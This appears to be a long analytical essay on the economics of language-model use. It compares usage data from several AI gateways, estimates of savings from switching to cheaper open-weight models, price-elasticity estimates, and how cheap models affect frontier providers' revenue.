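Most businesses on Azure don't appear to assign different models to different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% two years later, but most of those firms still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. The researchers conclude that firms were mostly experimenting with the other models rather than assigning them particular tasks.

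Vercel reports that in April 2026, teams sending between 1,000 and 10,000 requests a month regularly used three models on average, while teams sending more than ten million used 35. Vercel presents this as a sign that large customers route each kind of work to a suitable model.

The difference is smaller than it seems, partly because Vercel counts a model as in regular use once a team has sent it 100 requests in a month. For a team that sends ten million requests a month, that is 0.001% of its traffic, so it could send nearly everything to one model and still have dozens in "regular use". The biggest teams may also run many separate products, each with its own model. Azure offered a narrower choice, mostly of OpenAI models, and its data end almost a year before Vercel's.

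Both findings are consistent with modest but growing specialisation. They also suggest that many smaller firms haven't yet compared models for each job. A firm may use a capable model to sort messages because it already pays for one.

### Classification, extraction and summarisation are missing

None of these datasets shows what share of classification, extraction or summarisation goes to frontier models. OpenRouter uses a Google text classifier to label usage by topic, such as programming, translation or finance. A pipeline that extracts dates from contracts would probably count as legal, as would a lawyer's request for help with an argument. Software that labels the tone of market news would count as finance.

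The classifier also runs on only about 0.25% of prompts and reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The firm's instruction for sorting messages is 350 tokens long, or roughly 1,500 characters, and comes before the customer's message, so the classifier would read part of the description of the six desks and never reach the message. If it gave no topic a confidence of at least 50%, the study would leave the request out of its subject analysis.

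The data cover only customers who agree to the analysis in return for a small discount. Law firms and hospitals have more reason than most to refuse, so the low price that legal users seem to pay may partly reflect which legal users agreed.

Vercel's application groups can also mix routine and harder tasks. A "back-office agent" might classify an invoice, extract its total and then spend an hour resolving a dispute with a supplier. Vercel illustrates how a large team might use a cheap model to detect what a user wants and a fast one to write summaries, but it reports no figures for either job.

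Routine work looks even less important when use is measured in tokens. In April, 22% of Vercel's requests ended with the model calling a tool, such as a search or a program, and these requests accounted for 59% of the tokens. On average, they were about five times as long as other requests. Vercel gives a ratio of 2.6 because it compares tool-using requests with the average for all requests, including the tool-using ones.

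The firm's million messages a month come to 510 million tokens. If its supplier handled ten trillion tokens a month, the firm would account for only about 0.005% of them, even though the model had made a million decisions. Counting requests by task would be a better measure of how much routine work has moved to cheap models. Tokens and spending matter more to the companies that sell the models, and a large amount of short routine work may add little to either.

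### Whom each platform over-represents

| Source | Customers it over-represents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | App developers, start-ups and programmers | Customers who buy directly from a model's maker |
| Azure | Established companies, mostly using OpenAI models | Models Azure didn't offer, and anything after June 2025 |
| Vercel | Developers of web applications who can switch models easily | Companies that buy elsewhere or have long contracts |
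| Databricks | Companies that already manage their data with Databricks | Smaller firms and individual developers |

The share of work that goes to open-weight models can vary greatly between groups of customers. Databricks, which sells data software, tracks which models thousands of enterprises use through its gateway. Open-weight models handled only 7.3% of tokens there in July 2026, compared with 36% on Vercel. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that their share on Databricks had risen to 30.9% by November. Larger companies are therefore moving towards open-weight models as well as start-ups, but Vercel's share is a poor estimate for large companies.

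Gateways also attract customers who want to use several models, since a company that wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic. Tunguz notes that OpenRouter's rankings exclude traffic on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own services. This probably makes frontier models look less popular than they are. Gateway companies benefit if customers believe they need many models, so the companies' interpretations of the data deserve more caution than their token counts.

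The figures also go out of date quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and none of them had existed that February. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel now have a half-life of six weeks, with most traffic on models less than two months old. Routine pipelines may change more slowly because each switch requires another test. In November 2026, Databricks still gave the year-old GPT-5 Nano its own entry in a chart that grouped most older models together. One possible explanation is that some companies set up a cheap pipeline and left it alone, but Databricks doesn't say what they use the model for.

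The largest gap is work that never reaches a marketplace. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Constellation Research. At that rate, it may handle as much in a day or two as Vercel's gateway does in a month. Fireworks also says over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. Many of those models might do narrow, repetitive jobs, but a specialised model can still be large, like the Kimi model that Fireworks fine-tuned for legal work.

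Even Fireworks can't count the use of models that firms run on their own machines. These include the encoders that matched or beat large models at many labelling tasks, and the small models that hospitals use to keep patient records on site. The firm's million decisions a month would disappear from the data whether it replaced Haiku with a RoBERTa model it had trained itself or stopped sorting messages altogether.

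## Why do buyers pay for frontier models when cheaper ones seem good enough?

In mid-2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23, or 87% less, for open-weight ones. They still sent closed models about 80% of their tokens and 96% of their spending. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, call this a puzzle because the open-weight models weren't much worse. On graduate-level science questions, they scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on average. Open-weight models were also catching up faster. They took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on those questions in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

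The 87% figure doesn't adjust for differences in ability between the models customers bought. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar discount at equal measured intelligence, so the low price isn't just the result of customers choosing weak open-weight models. The discount is now smaller at the top of the market. In September 2026, the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It scored two points lower than Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

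### How Nagle and Yue reach $24.8 billion

In their analysis, an open-weight model dominates a closed one if it scores higher on a benchmark and costs less. For example, Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model scored 75% on the science questions and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Open-weight models dominated 92% of the closed models, and those dominated models handled 79% of all tokens processed by closed models.

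Nagle and Yue then simulated a switch. For each week from June to August 2025, they moved all the tokens from every dominated closed model to an open-weight model that dominated it:

saving = tokens × (closed price − open-weight price)

When several open-weight models qualified, the study calculated savings separately for the highest-scoring one, the cheapest one and the one with the best ratio of score to price, and repeated this with four benchmarks. Across these calculations, customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their spending, with a median of 70.6%.

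Nagle and Yue needed the market's total size to estimate savings across it. They used figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which they read as $3.5 billion of spending in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to those figures gives $35.1 billion for 2025, and 70.6% of that is $24.8 billion.

The curve matters a great deal because it assumes spending more than tripled between the first and second halves of the year. Nagle and Yue's appendix gives totals for two other curves. The table applies the same 70.6% to each and adds a version based on a different reading of Menlo's figures.

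| Assumption about 2025 | Total spending | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Power-law growth | $24.9 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Growth in a straight line | $21.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Exponential growth, with Menlo's figures as annual rates | $9.5 billion | $6.7 billion |

The last row is based on how Demirer and colleagues describe the same Menlo figures. They say spending rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, which sounds like an annual rate measured at two dates. If so, Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate is almost four times too high.

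### Is OpenRouter typical?

All these estimates also depend on the rest of the market resembling OpenRouter, which handled about 1% of spending by Nagle and Yue's preferred measure. They argue that using OpenRouter data makes their estimate cautious, because people who join a platform built for switching are probably more willing than most to try open-weight models. That seems plausible for hosted models, but it doesn't apply to fine-tuned or self-hosted ones, which the data don't include.

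OpenRouter is unusual because its customers evidently bought much less from OpenAI than other businesses did. In another of their market estimates, Nagle and Yue compared OpenAI's sales on OpenRouter with its estimated sales to developers everywhere, and scaled up to a total market of $60.4 billion. OpenAI's developer sales were only about $2 billion a year in that calculation, which would have given the company about 3% of the market.

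In one week of September 2025, Anthropic received about 62% of the money that went to the ten largest model developers on OpenRouter. Much of the possible saving therefore depends on whether people using Claude, often for programming, could have done the same work with an open-weight model.

The simulation also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which the tests of reasoning models showed is often wrong.

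Buyers could have had some of these savings without switching to open-weight models. Nagle and Yue also estimated the effect of the reverse switch, moving users of open-weight models to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This would have raised total spending on OpenRouter by only 1.0–3.5%. Open-weight models received about 4% of spending, so their users would have paid roughly 25–85% more, far less than the average price gap suggests. Cheap closed models such as Gemini Flash-Lite were already close competitors. Part of the question, then, is why buyers overlooked cheaper models of any kind.

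### Do benchmarks measure what buyers need?

Among models with similar prices and benchmark scores, open-weight models received 63–88% less use than closed ones, according to a regression in the same paper. The regression can't show whether this difference comes from habit or from a real advantage that the benchmarks miss.

The four benchmarks cover science questions, general knowledge, programming and people's votes on chatbot answers. The programming test uses coding-contest problems, and Nagle and Yue note that it differs from tests of work on real software projects. A contest score is of little use to a developer who needs a model to change ten connected files without breaking any of them. None of the benchmarks covers routine work either.

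Nagle and Yue acknowledge this and describe the $24.8 billion as the value buyers place on whatever the benchmarks and prices leave out. On that reading, buyers could be spending the money because they are poorly informed, because they get better service, or both, so it isn't necessarily wasted.

### Why buyers may stay with a model they don't need

Switching models costs money before it saves any, because the buyer has to test the new model, rewrite prompts that suit the old one and approve a new supplier. Eastwood writes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimated savings leave out these costs.

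In the simulation, switching lowered the average price from $1.72 to $0.50 per million tokens. At those prices, the firm that sorts a million messages a month would save about $620 a month. If switching took $5,000 of staff time, the firm would need eight months to recover that cost, and better models would have appeared by then. Waiting could therefore make sense for that firm even though the cheaper model is good enough. A firm with a hundred times the volume would recover the same cost in under three days, so it would have little reason to wait.

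Some buyers also don't know what models are available, or have false beliefs about them. Nagle and Yue have met organisations that think using an open-weight model exposes their data to competitors, although the data stays on a firm's own servers if it runs the model there. Employees may prefer a famous supplier because nobody will blame them if it fails.

Most firms in Azure's records put nearly all their use on a single model, which is consistent with this kind of inertia. But the data would look the same if a firm had compared ten models and kept the best, or had only one use for a language model. Buying rules probably explain little of the pattern, since a customer can usually try another model on Azure without finding a new supplier.

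Buyers on OpenRouter often changed models rather than simply leaving old software alone, but many stayed with the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, it took most of its use from earlier Sonnets and had little effect on other companies' models. Prompts written for one version probably work fairly well on the next, which makes switching easy. Developers may also have liked Claude for reasons that the benchmarks didn't capture.

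### When the expensive model is worth it

The price gap between closed and open-weight models is large as a percentage but often small next to the cost of someone's time. In mid-2025, a million tokens cost $1.63 more from a closed model than from an open-weight one, which pays for 98 seconds of work at $60 an hour. A coding agent can use a million tokens on one task, so a programmer at that rate who had to spend two extra minutes fixing the cheaper model's work would lose money by choosing it.

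In the firm's pipeline, a million tokens covers about 2,000 messages. If each misfiled message costs 17 cents, the closed model would have to avoid about ten more errors per million tokens, an improvement of half a percentage point, to justify the extra $1.63. It improved by more than that in some of the classification tests, but in others it was no better or did worse. At those prices, a buyer couldn't assume that either model was the better deal.

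Rare failures give buyers another reason to be cautious about switching to a cheaper model. A benchmark with a few hundred questions is unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 calls, but a firm making a million calls a month would see it about 100 times. If the fault is a missed fraud report, it could cost more than the cheaper model saves. A firm that has used a model for a year knows roughly how it fails, even if it fails as often as a new one would. Nagle and Yue add that a large supplier may offer legal recourse that a small hosting company can't.

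Using one strong model for everything also saves work. Suppose the firm has ten pipelines, each handling 10,000 messages a month like the ones in the sorting example. Running all ten on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $440 a month. Choosing a different cheap model for each could save most of that, but someone would have to keep track of ten models and retest whenever a supplier replaced one.

These explanations are weakest for one narrow, high-volume task, such as sorting the firm's million messages. A cheaper model saves a lot of money there, and a small test would show how much better the frontier model does the task, if at all.

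### Trust in Chinese models

Nagle and Yue name six open-weight models that account for much of the dominance they found, and five come from Chinese companies. A buyer who won't use Chinese models could therefore have obtained only part of the estimated savings.

The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue in a joint report published on 20 November that such caution is justified. They compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid to remove it under a $5 billion programme. The chairs also say that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's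 *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

According to one investigation, Airbnb uses a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Another version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. This is evidence that Airbnb finds open-weight models good enough for these routine tasks. It doesn't show that small models are enough, because Qwen models range from under a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters.

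DoorDash told the investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and running costs of at least $5,000. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that this became public only after an outside developer identified the original model. Cursor's customers couldn't have weighed the risks of a Chinese model if they didn't know they were using one.

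None of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment on the report, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had responded to the investigation in May, saying that Airbnb wasn't a customer of Alibaba, gave no data to Chinese companies and also used American open-weight models (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer.

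Chesky's answer deals with the fear that customer data will reach China, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces this risk. His answer doesn't deal with their other concern, that a model keeps whatever behaviour its developer trained into it. Bot Mutiny says the report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. That is a serious concern for a coding tool, but much less so for software that can only return one of six labels.

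Buyers of Chinese models also risk losing access to future versions. The chairs warn that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. A firm can keep running a model it has already downloaded, so these restrictions matter more for upgrades than for existing pipelines. American law could be a greater problem, because the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. A government contractor therefore has good reason to pay more for a model it won't have to remove.

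DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had an interest in telling worried lawmakers that it wasn't dependent on Chinese suppliers, but the difference between the two estimates still suggests that the difficulty of switching depends more on the surrounding software than on the model.

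### Why did so many buyers move in 2026?

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway grew fivefold between April and August 2026, but the shift to these models looked much smaller among businesses in general. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, tracks its customers' AI spending. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that in July, 6.1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for a platform that serves open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, and both were still growing.

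The Ramp figures count businesses rather than tokens, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference. They also miss firms that run models on their own hardware, and perhaps those that use them through a large cloud company. IANS makes a similar point about Airbnb and DoorDash, which pay nothing to the developers of the models they use. The 6.1% is therefore a low estimate of the share of businesses that use open-weight models, though most businesses probably still bought from the large American companies.

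The large shift in model use on Vercel within four months is evidence that rewriting prompts and testing weren't major obstacles, at least for customers who can change models with one line of code. Habit and lack of information are harder to rule out. Some buyers may have started looking for alternatives only when their bills became painful, or when other companies announced that they had switched.

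Smaller gaps in benchmark scores don't seem to explain the move to open-weight models. Mozilla puts their lag behind closed models at about four months in 2026, no shorter than the 13 weeks Nagle and Yue measured a year earlier, though the two used different tests. The price discount for choosing an open-weight model at the top of the market had also shrunk. If buyers cared only about relative scores and prices, they had at least as much reason to switch in 2025.

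But a model that stays four months behind an improving frontier still gets better. Eventually it can do a given job well enough that a more capable model adds little. This could explain why developers moved agent work when they did, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could handle long tasks that earlier open-weight models may have failed. It is a poor explanation for sorting messages or copying dates from contracts, which cheaper models could often handle before 2026. If firms were still paying frontier prices for that work, habit is the more likely reason.

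Several companies have divided their work this way. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6 and keeps Fable for the hardest jobs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026). Fang said the combination cost less and worked much better than Anthropic's models alone. Thomson Reuters has moved document review from Claude to a model it developed from Qwen, Nolan reports. The start-up Lindy replaced Anthropic's models entirely with DeepSeek V4. Companies that tried to switch and gave up are less likely to announce it, so these examples don't show how often switching works.

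Many customers of the closed companies were buying cheaper models rather than frontier ones. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. The other Anthropic models they bought cost about half as much per token as Fable 5, on average. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian concludes that Fable reached the limit of what businesses will pay when a cheaper model is good enough, though some customers may not have tested it yet.

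## Do lower prices raise total spending on language models?

Buyers who switch to a cheaper model spend less on their existing work, but the lower price may also lead them to give models more work. In most estimates, spending on the added work roughly offsets the savings, but none of these estimates covers the whole market. Lower prices probably increase routine work less than other uses, because a firm has a limited number of messages to sort.

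### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when price changes by 1%. For large price changes, a common simplification is that elasticity stays constant:

new use / old use = (new price / old price)^elasticity

At an elasticity of −1, halving the price doubles use and leaves spending unchanged. At −0.5, use rises by 41%, so spending falls by 29%. At −1.5, use rises by 183%, so spending rises by 41%.

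In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees the same "Jevons paradox" in AI (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*).

The Jevons paradox concerns total use of a resource, which for language models is computing. If a model needs half as much computing per token, total computing rises only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. Demirer and colleagues show that when sellers charge what the computing costs them, spending rises under the same condition. Almost anything sells more when it gets cheaper, so an increase in token use is not enough to show the paradox, though people often cite it as if it were.

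### The falling price of a fixed ability

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price for GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. A later version of their study, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares this with long-distance phone calls in America, which took 15 years to get 90% cheaper after deregulation. It attributes the fall in model prices to smaller models matching older large ones, more efficient hardware and software, and competition.

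Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a much slower decline in cost, very roughly five- to tenfold per year, or 25- to 100-fold over two years. Demirer and colleagues track the price per input token of the cheapest model with a given benchmark score, so a model that reasons at length can look cheaper than it is. Epoch AI also considers how many tokens the work takes. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only roughly threefold in eight months.

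Both estimates rely on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained on larger ones' answers tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. The price of completing real tasks may therefore have fallen more slowly than the estimates indicate.

The average price OpenRouter's customers paid hardly fell during 2025. It stayed at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers moved to better models as those became affordable. Some makers also charged more for each new flagship. Tunguz notes that the output price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 per million tokens over four generations.

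A firm that only needs its messages sorted can use a model just good enough for that and keep most of the saving from lower prices. A programmer who keeps upgrading may get a better model at the same price per token. If the programmer then uses more tokens, spending rises because the models improved while the price stayed the same, which an elasticity based on token prices doesn't capture.

### Price differences between hosts

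To estimate elasticity, Demirer and colleagues used open-weight models that several companies host on OpenRouter. The hosts all run the same model, so a cheaper host isn't selling a less capable one. Each of the 32,539 observations gives one host's price and token count for one model on one day. In simplified form, the regression is:

log(tokens) = elasticity × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and prompt limit + fixed effects

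The fixed effects control for differences other than price. When the researchers adjusted only for the date, they got an elasticity of −0.55, which probably understates the effect of price because better models both cost more and attract more users. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, which also adjusts for daily changes in each model's popularity and for lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation, was −1.11.

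At a price elasticity of −1.11, halving the price would raise total spending by about 8%. But the standard error is 0.22, which gives a 95% range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5. The true elasticity could therefore be on either side of −1, so a price cut could raise or lower spending.

Even a precise figure would apply to one host's sales rather than the whole market. Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens of the same model at $0.20 per million, for a total of $40. One cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of −1.11, it sells about 112.4 million tokens and earns slightly more. If all the extra tokens come from the other host, total use stays the same and total spending falls to $37.75. The whole market's response includes only new use, so it must be smaller than one host's response.

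Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software can choose the host for them and takes price into account. The regression also leaves out closed models, whose prices hardly differ between hosts, so it provides no direct evidence on demand for models like Claude Fable.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, includes closed models. Individual models' list prices barely changed over the 27 weeks studied, so Lisk combined models into groups, such as one company's flagships, and tracked each group's average price. The resulting elasticity was −0.78 when Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter. It was −1.10 when Lisk instead assumed that the market was one and a half times the size of OpenRouter.

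These figures still include customers who switch from one group to another. Under the first assumption, Lisk's equations imply that if every price fell by 1%, use on OpenRouter would rise by only about 0.1%. That number is weak evidence because it depends on a guess about the size of the market, but it shows how much smaller the whole market's response to lower prices can be than a single product's.

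None of this rules out a large response to lower prices over several years. A firm that still sorts messages by hand won't build a pipeline because one host cut its price, but it might after prices have fallen for three years. Demirer and colleagues make this point and note that it fits the huge growth in token use.

That growth doesn't prove demand is elastic either. Weekly use of the models Lisk studied tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, while their list prices barely changed. New models arrived during those months, and OpenRouter itself was growing. GTMnow's *The Token Price Collapse (And Why AI Costs Still Increase)* reports that Google's monthly tokens rose about 330-fold in two years, but many things besides prices changed for Google in that time.

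### A trendline across different models

On the same platform, Aubakirova and colleagues report a far weaker relationship, in which a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. They call demand "relatively price-inelastic." But their figure is the slope of a line drawn through points that each represent a different model, without holding quality fixed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, 38 times as much as a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and was used about 9,000 times as much. Sonnet was a much better model, and many people wanted it despite the price, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen's host could attract more customers by raising its price to $1.96. Differences in quality also distort Demirer and colleagues' first estimate, though less, and that estimate doubled once they compared hosts of the same model.

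The table shows what would happen to spending if each figure did apply to the whole market and every price halved.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Elasticity | Spending after prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models | −0.05 to −0.07 | 52% of before |
| Demirer and colleagues, adjusting only for date | Different models and hosts | −0.55 | 73% |
| Lisk, larger assumed market | Groups of models over time | −0.78 | 86% |
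| Lisk, smaller assumed market | Groups of models over time | −1.10 | 107% |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred | Hosts of the same model | −1.11 | 108% |

The last three rows probably overstate spending because they include switching as growth. The first two are too low as measures of how buyers respond to the price of a given model, but not necessarily too low for the market as a whole.

### The price cuts of summer 2026

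By September 2026, model sellers were in a price war. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna halved costs for its top business customers compared with the previous versions. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Mills wrote that use was "increasing dramatically" as prices fell.

The article's only usage figure is a 172% rise in one week for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had come out that month and went to the top of OpenRouter's ranking. Use of a new model can grow that quickly when people switch from older ones, so the figure is weak evidence about total use and no evidence about total spending.

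On total spending, Mills cites a client report by the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm had published a similar argument with data in August, in Flight's *Elastic Expectations* (2026). *Elastic Expectations* compares a 40% fall in token prices since the end of June with Ramp's records of its customers' spending on AI. In July, the 1% of firms that spend most on AI per employee raised that spending by 49%, compared with 25% for the top 10% and 9% for the median firm. Flight tentatively concludes that demand is elastic.

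The 40% comes from an index by the data company Silicon Data, which, according to an earlier Citadel Securities note, reflects both which models people use and what each one costs. If the firm moved its messages from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5, its average price would fall by almost 99% without any seller cutting a price. Part of the 40% may therefore be diversion to cheaper models. In June, Rogelberg used the same index to report that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but the doubling more likely meant that the average token had become more expensive.

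The spending figures include subscriptions and rented processors as well as tokens. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and some firms may have spent more that month to try new models.

Figures from the same source a month later support the opposite conclusion, so the answer depends on which month is chosen. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ramp's top 1% of firms cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, although prices were still falling. If the two months' figures are comparable, these firms were still spending about a third more than in June.

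Even the size of the price drop depends on which customers are counted. Ramp's customers paid 41% less per million tokens in early September than in March. YipitData, another data company, found that prices had fallen only 6% for the year to date, and its large cloud customers were sending more of their tokens to high-end models. The periods differ, but the two figures would still produce very different elasticities.

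Flight's best evidence for the original form of the paradox is the price of renting processors. One measure for Nvidia's H100 chip fell 41% from its May peak, then rose 20% from its June low, while tokens kept getting cheaper. The recovery suggests that demand for computing held up, though it could also reflect work other than answering customers' requests, such as training new models.

### OpenAI's discount on OpenRouter

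A discount on two OpenAI models came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI sold its new low-priced model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra at half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Three days in, OpenAI also cut its list prices, which brought the total reduction to 90% for Luna and 60% for Terra. The more capable Sol stayed at full price. The table compares the discount period with the weeks before it, with spending calculated as price times use.

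| Model | Price | Daily tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1 times | 13.8 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 times | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Spending on both discounted models rose, and Sol's small increase suggests that the novelty of GPT-5.6 wasn't the main reason. But customers could have moved existing work from elsewhere. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and OpenRouter calculates that about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models.

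That calculation doesn't show how much of the use was new. Shares add up to 100%, so a model that grows faster than the rest takes share from them even if nobody switches. Most other companies' token counts rose during the discount. But some of the growth could be existing use that moved to OpenRouter, because anyone who had been buying Luna directly from OpenAI could halve their bill by buying it there instead.

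When the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. OpenRouter attributes this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Much of the increase during the discount may likewise reflect a few customers' plans rather than the lower price.

### Does cheaper routine work mean more of it?

Luna's growth is the closest thing to evidence on routine work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) recommends Luna for classification, content processing and customer-service automation. But OpenRouter's figures don't show what customers used it for, and none of the studies compares how many documents firms label or summarise before and after a price cut.

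Aubakirova and colleagues found that translation, legal and trivia requests were cheap but used relatively few tokens. They suggest that these tasks may already be "solved", with a good-enough model available at a low price. Low token use despite low prices would be consistent with a limit on how much of this work there is to do, though the requests may just be short.

The firm's million messages show why a limit is plausible. Sorting them cost $550 a month with Haiku 4.5 and costs $55 with Haiku 5.5. To keep its spending level, the firm would need ten million messages, but customers don't write more often because sorting has become cheaper. Its bill can still grow in other ways:

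spending = documents × calls per document × tokens per call × average price per token

| Change | Calls per month | Tokens per month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, as now | 1 million | 510 million | $55 |
| Ask three separate questions about each message | 3 million | 1,530 million | $165 |
| Add 2,000 tokens of the customer's earlier messages | 1 million | 2,510 million | $255 |
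| Write 200 tokens of reasoning before each label | 1 million | 710 million | $155 |
| Move to Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 million | 510 million | $1,100 |

If the firm keeps using Haiku, no single change would raise its bill back to the $550 it paid before the price cut. All three changes together would raise it to $1,065, almost twice the old bill, for sorting the same million messages. Moving to Sonnet would have a similar effect without using more tokens.

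In the wider market, longer calls and better models seem to account for much of the growth. Rogelberg cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that token costs halved during 2025 while use rose by 450%, which would multiply spending by 2.75. They attribute the increase to firms upgrading their models, using more tokens per query and giving models bigger tasks. But according to Tunguz, Coinbase kept its costs flat even as its token use grew exponentially, and Lindy says its move to DeepSeek saves it millions of dollars.

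Cheap models may also bring in work that nobody gave to a model before. Demirer and colleagues found that after Google released the fast, inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, total use on OpenRouter grew roughly in line with use of the new model, with no obvious loss for other models. But they looked at only about 20 days before and after the release, and one large application joining the platform at that time would have produced the same pattern.

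The most likely source of new routine work is documents that firms already have but don't process. A company that records all its support calls and reviews 1% of them could have a model summarise the rest. Its use of the model might jump a hundredfold when the price falls far enough, then stop growing once the model covers every call. Similarly, labelling five years of the firm's old messages would cost $3,300 with Haiku 5.5 instead of $33,000 with Haiku 4.5. The lower price might persuade the firm to do it, but the firm would only need to do it once.

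Further price cuts would make little difference to the firm's sorting, because the model's price is already a tiny part of the cost of each label. If Haiku gets 95% of messages right and an error costs 17 cents, errors cost 0.85 cents per message on average, about 150 times the price of the call. Halving Haiku's price would lower the combined cost by about 0.3%. If the firm still sorts other messages by hand because mistakes are too expensive, it needs a more accurate model rather than a cheaper one to automate that work.

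## What do cheaper models do to the revenue of frontier providers?

Cheaper models take some paid work away from frontier providers, but they also attract work nobody was paying for before. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the summer of 2026, while many companies were trying to cut their AI bills. It is much harder to tell how fast it would have grown without cheap rivals.

### Diversion and new use

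Suppose a provider sells 100 units of work at $5 each, and a rival introduces a model that costs $0.20 a unit. If 60 units move to the rival, the provider's revenue falls from $500 to $200, and its remaining sales have to grow 2.5-fold to make up the loss. The rival earns only $12 from those units, and buyers save $288. But the rival might instead attract 150 units of new work, such as summaries of old support calls that nobody would have paid $5 for. In that case, the provider's revenue stays at $500.

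| | Provider's revenue | Rival's revenue | Cheap model's share of volume | Cheap model's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheap model | $500 | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60 units move to the rival | $200 | $12 | 60% | 5.7% |
| 150 units of new work | $500 | $30 | 60% | 5.7% |

The cheap model ends up with the same shares whether its work is new or moved from the frontier provider, so market shares alone can't show how much work the frontier provider has lost. Total spending differs between the two cases, falling to $212 if the work moves and rising to $530 if it is new.

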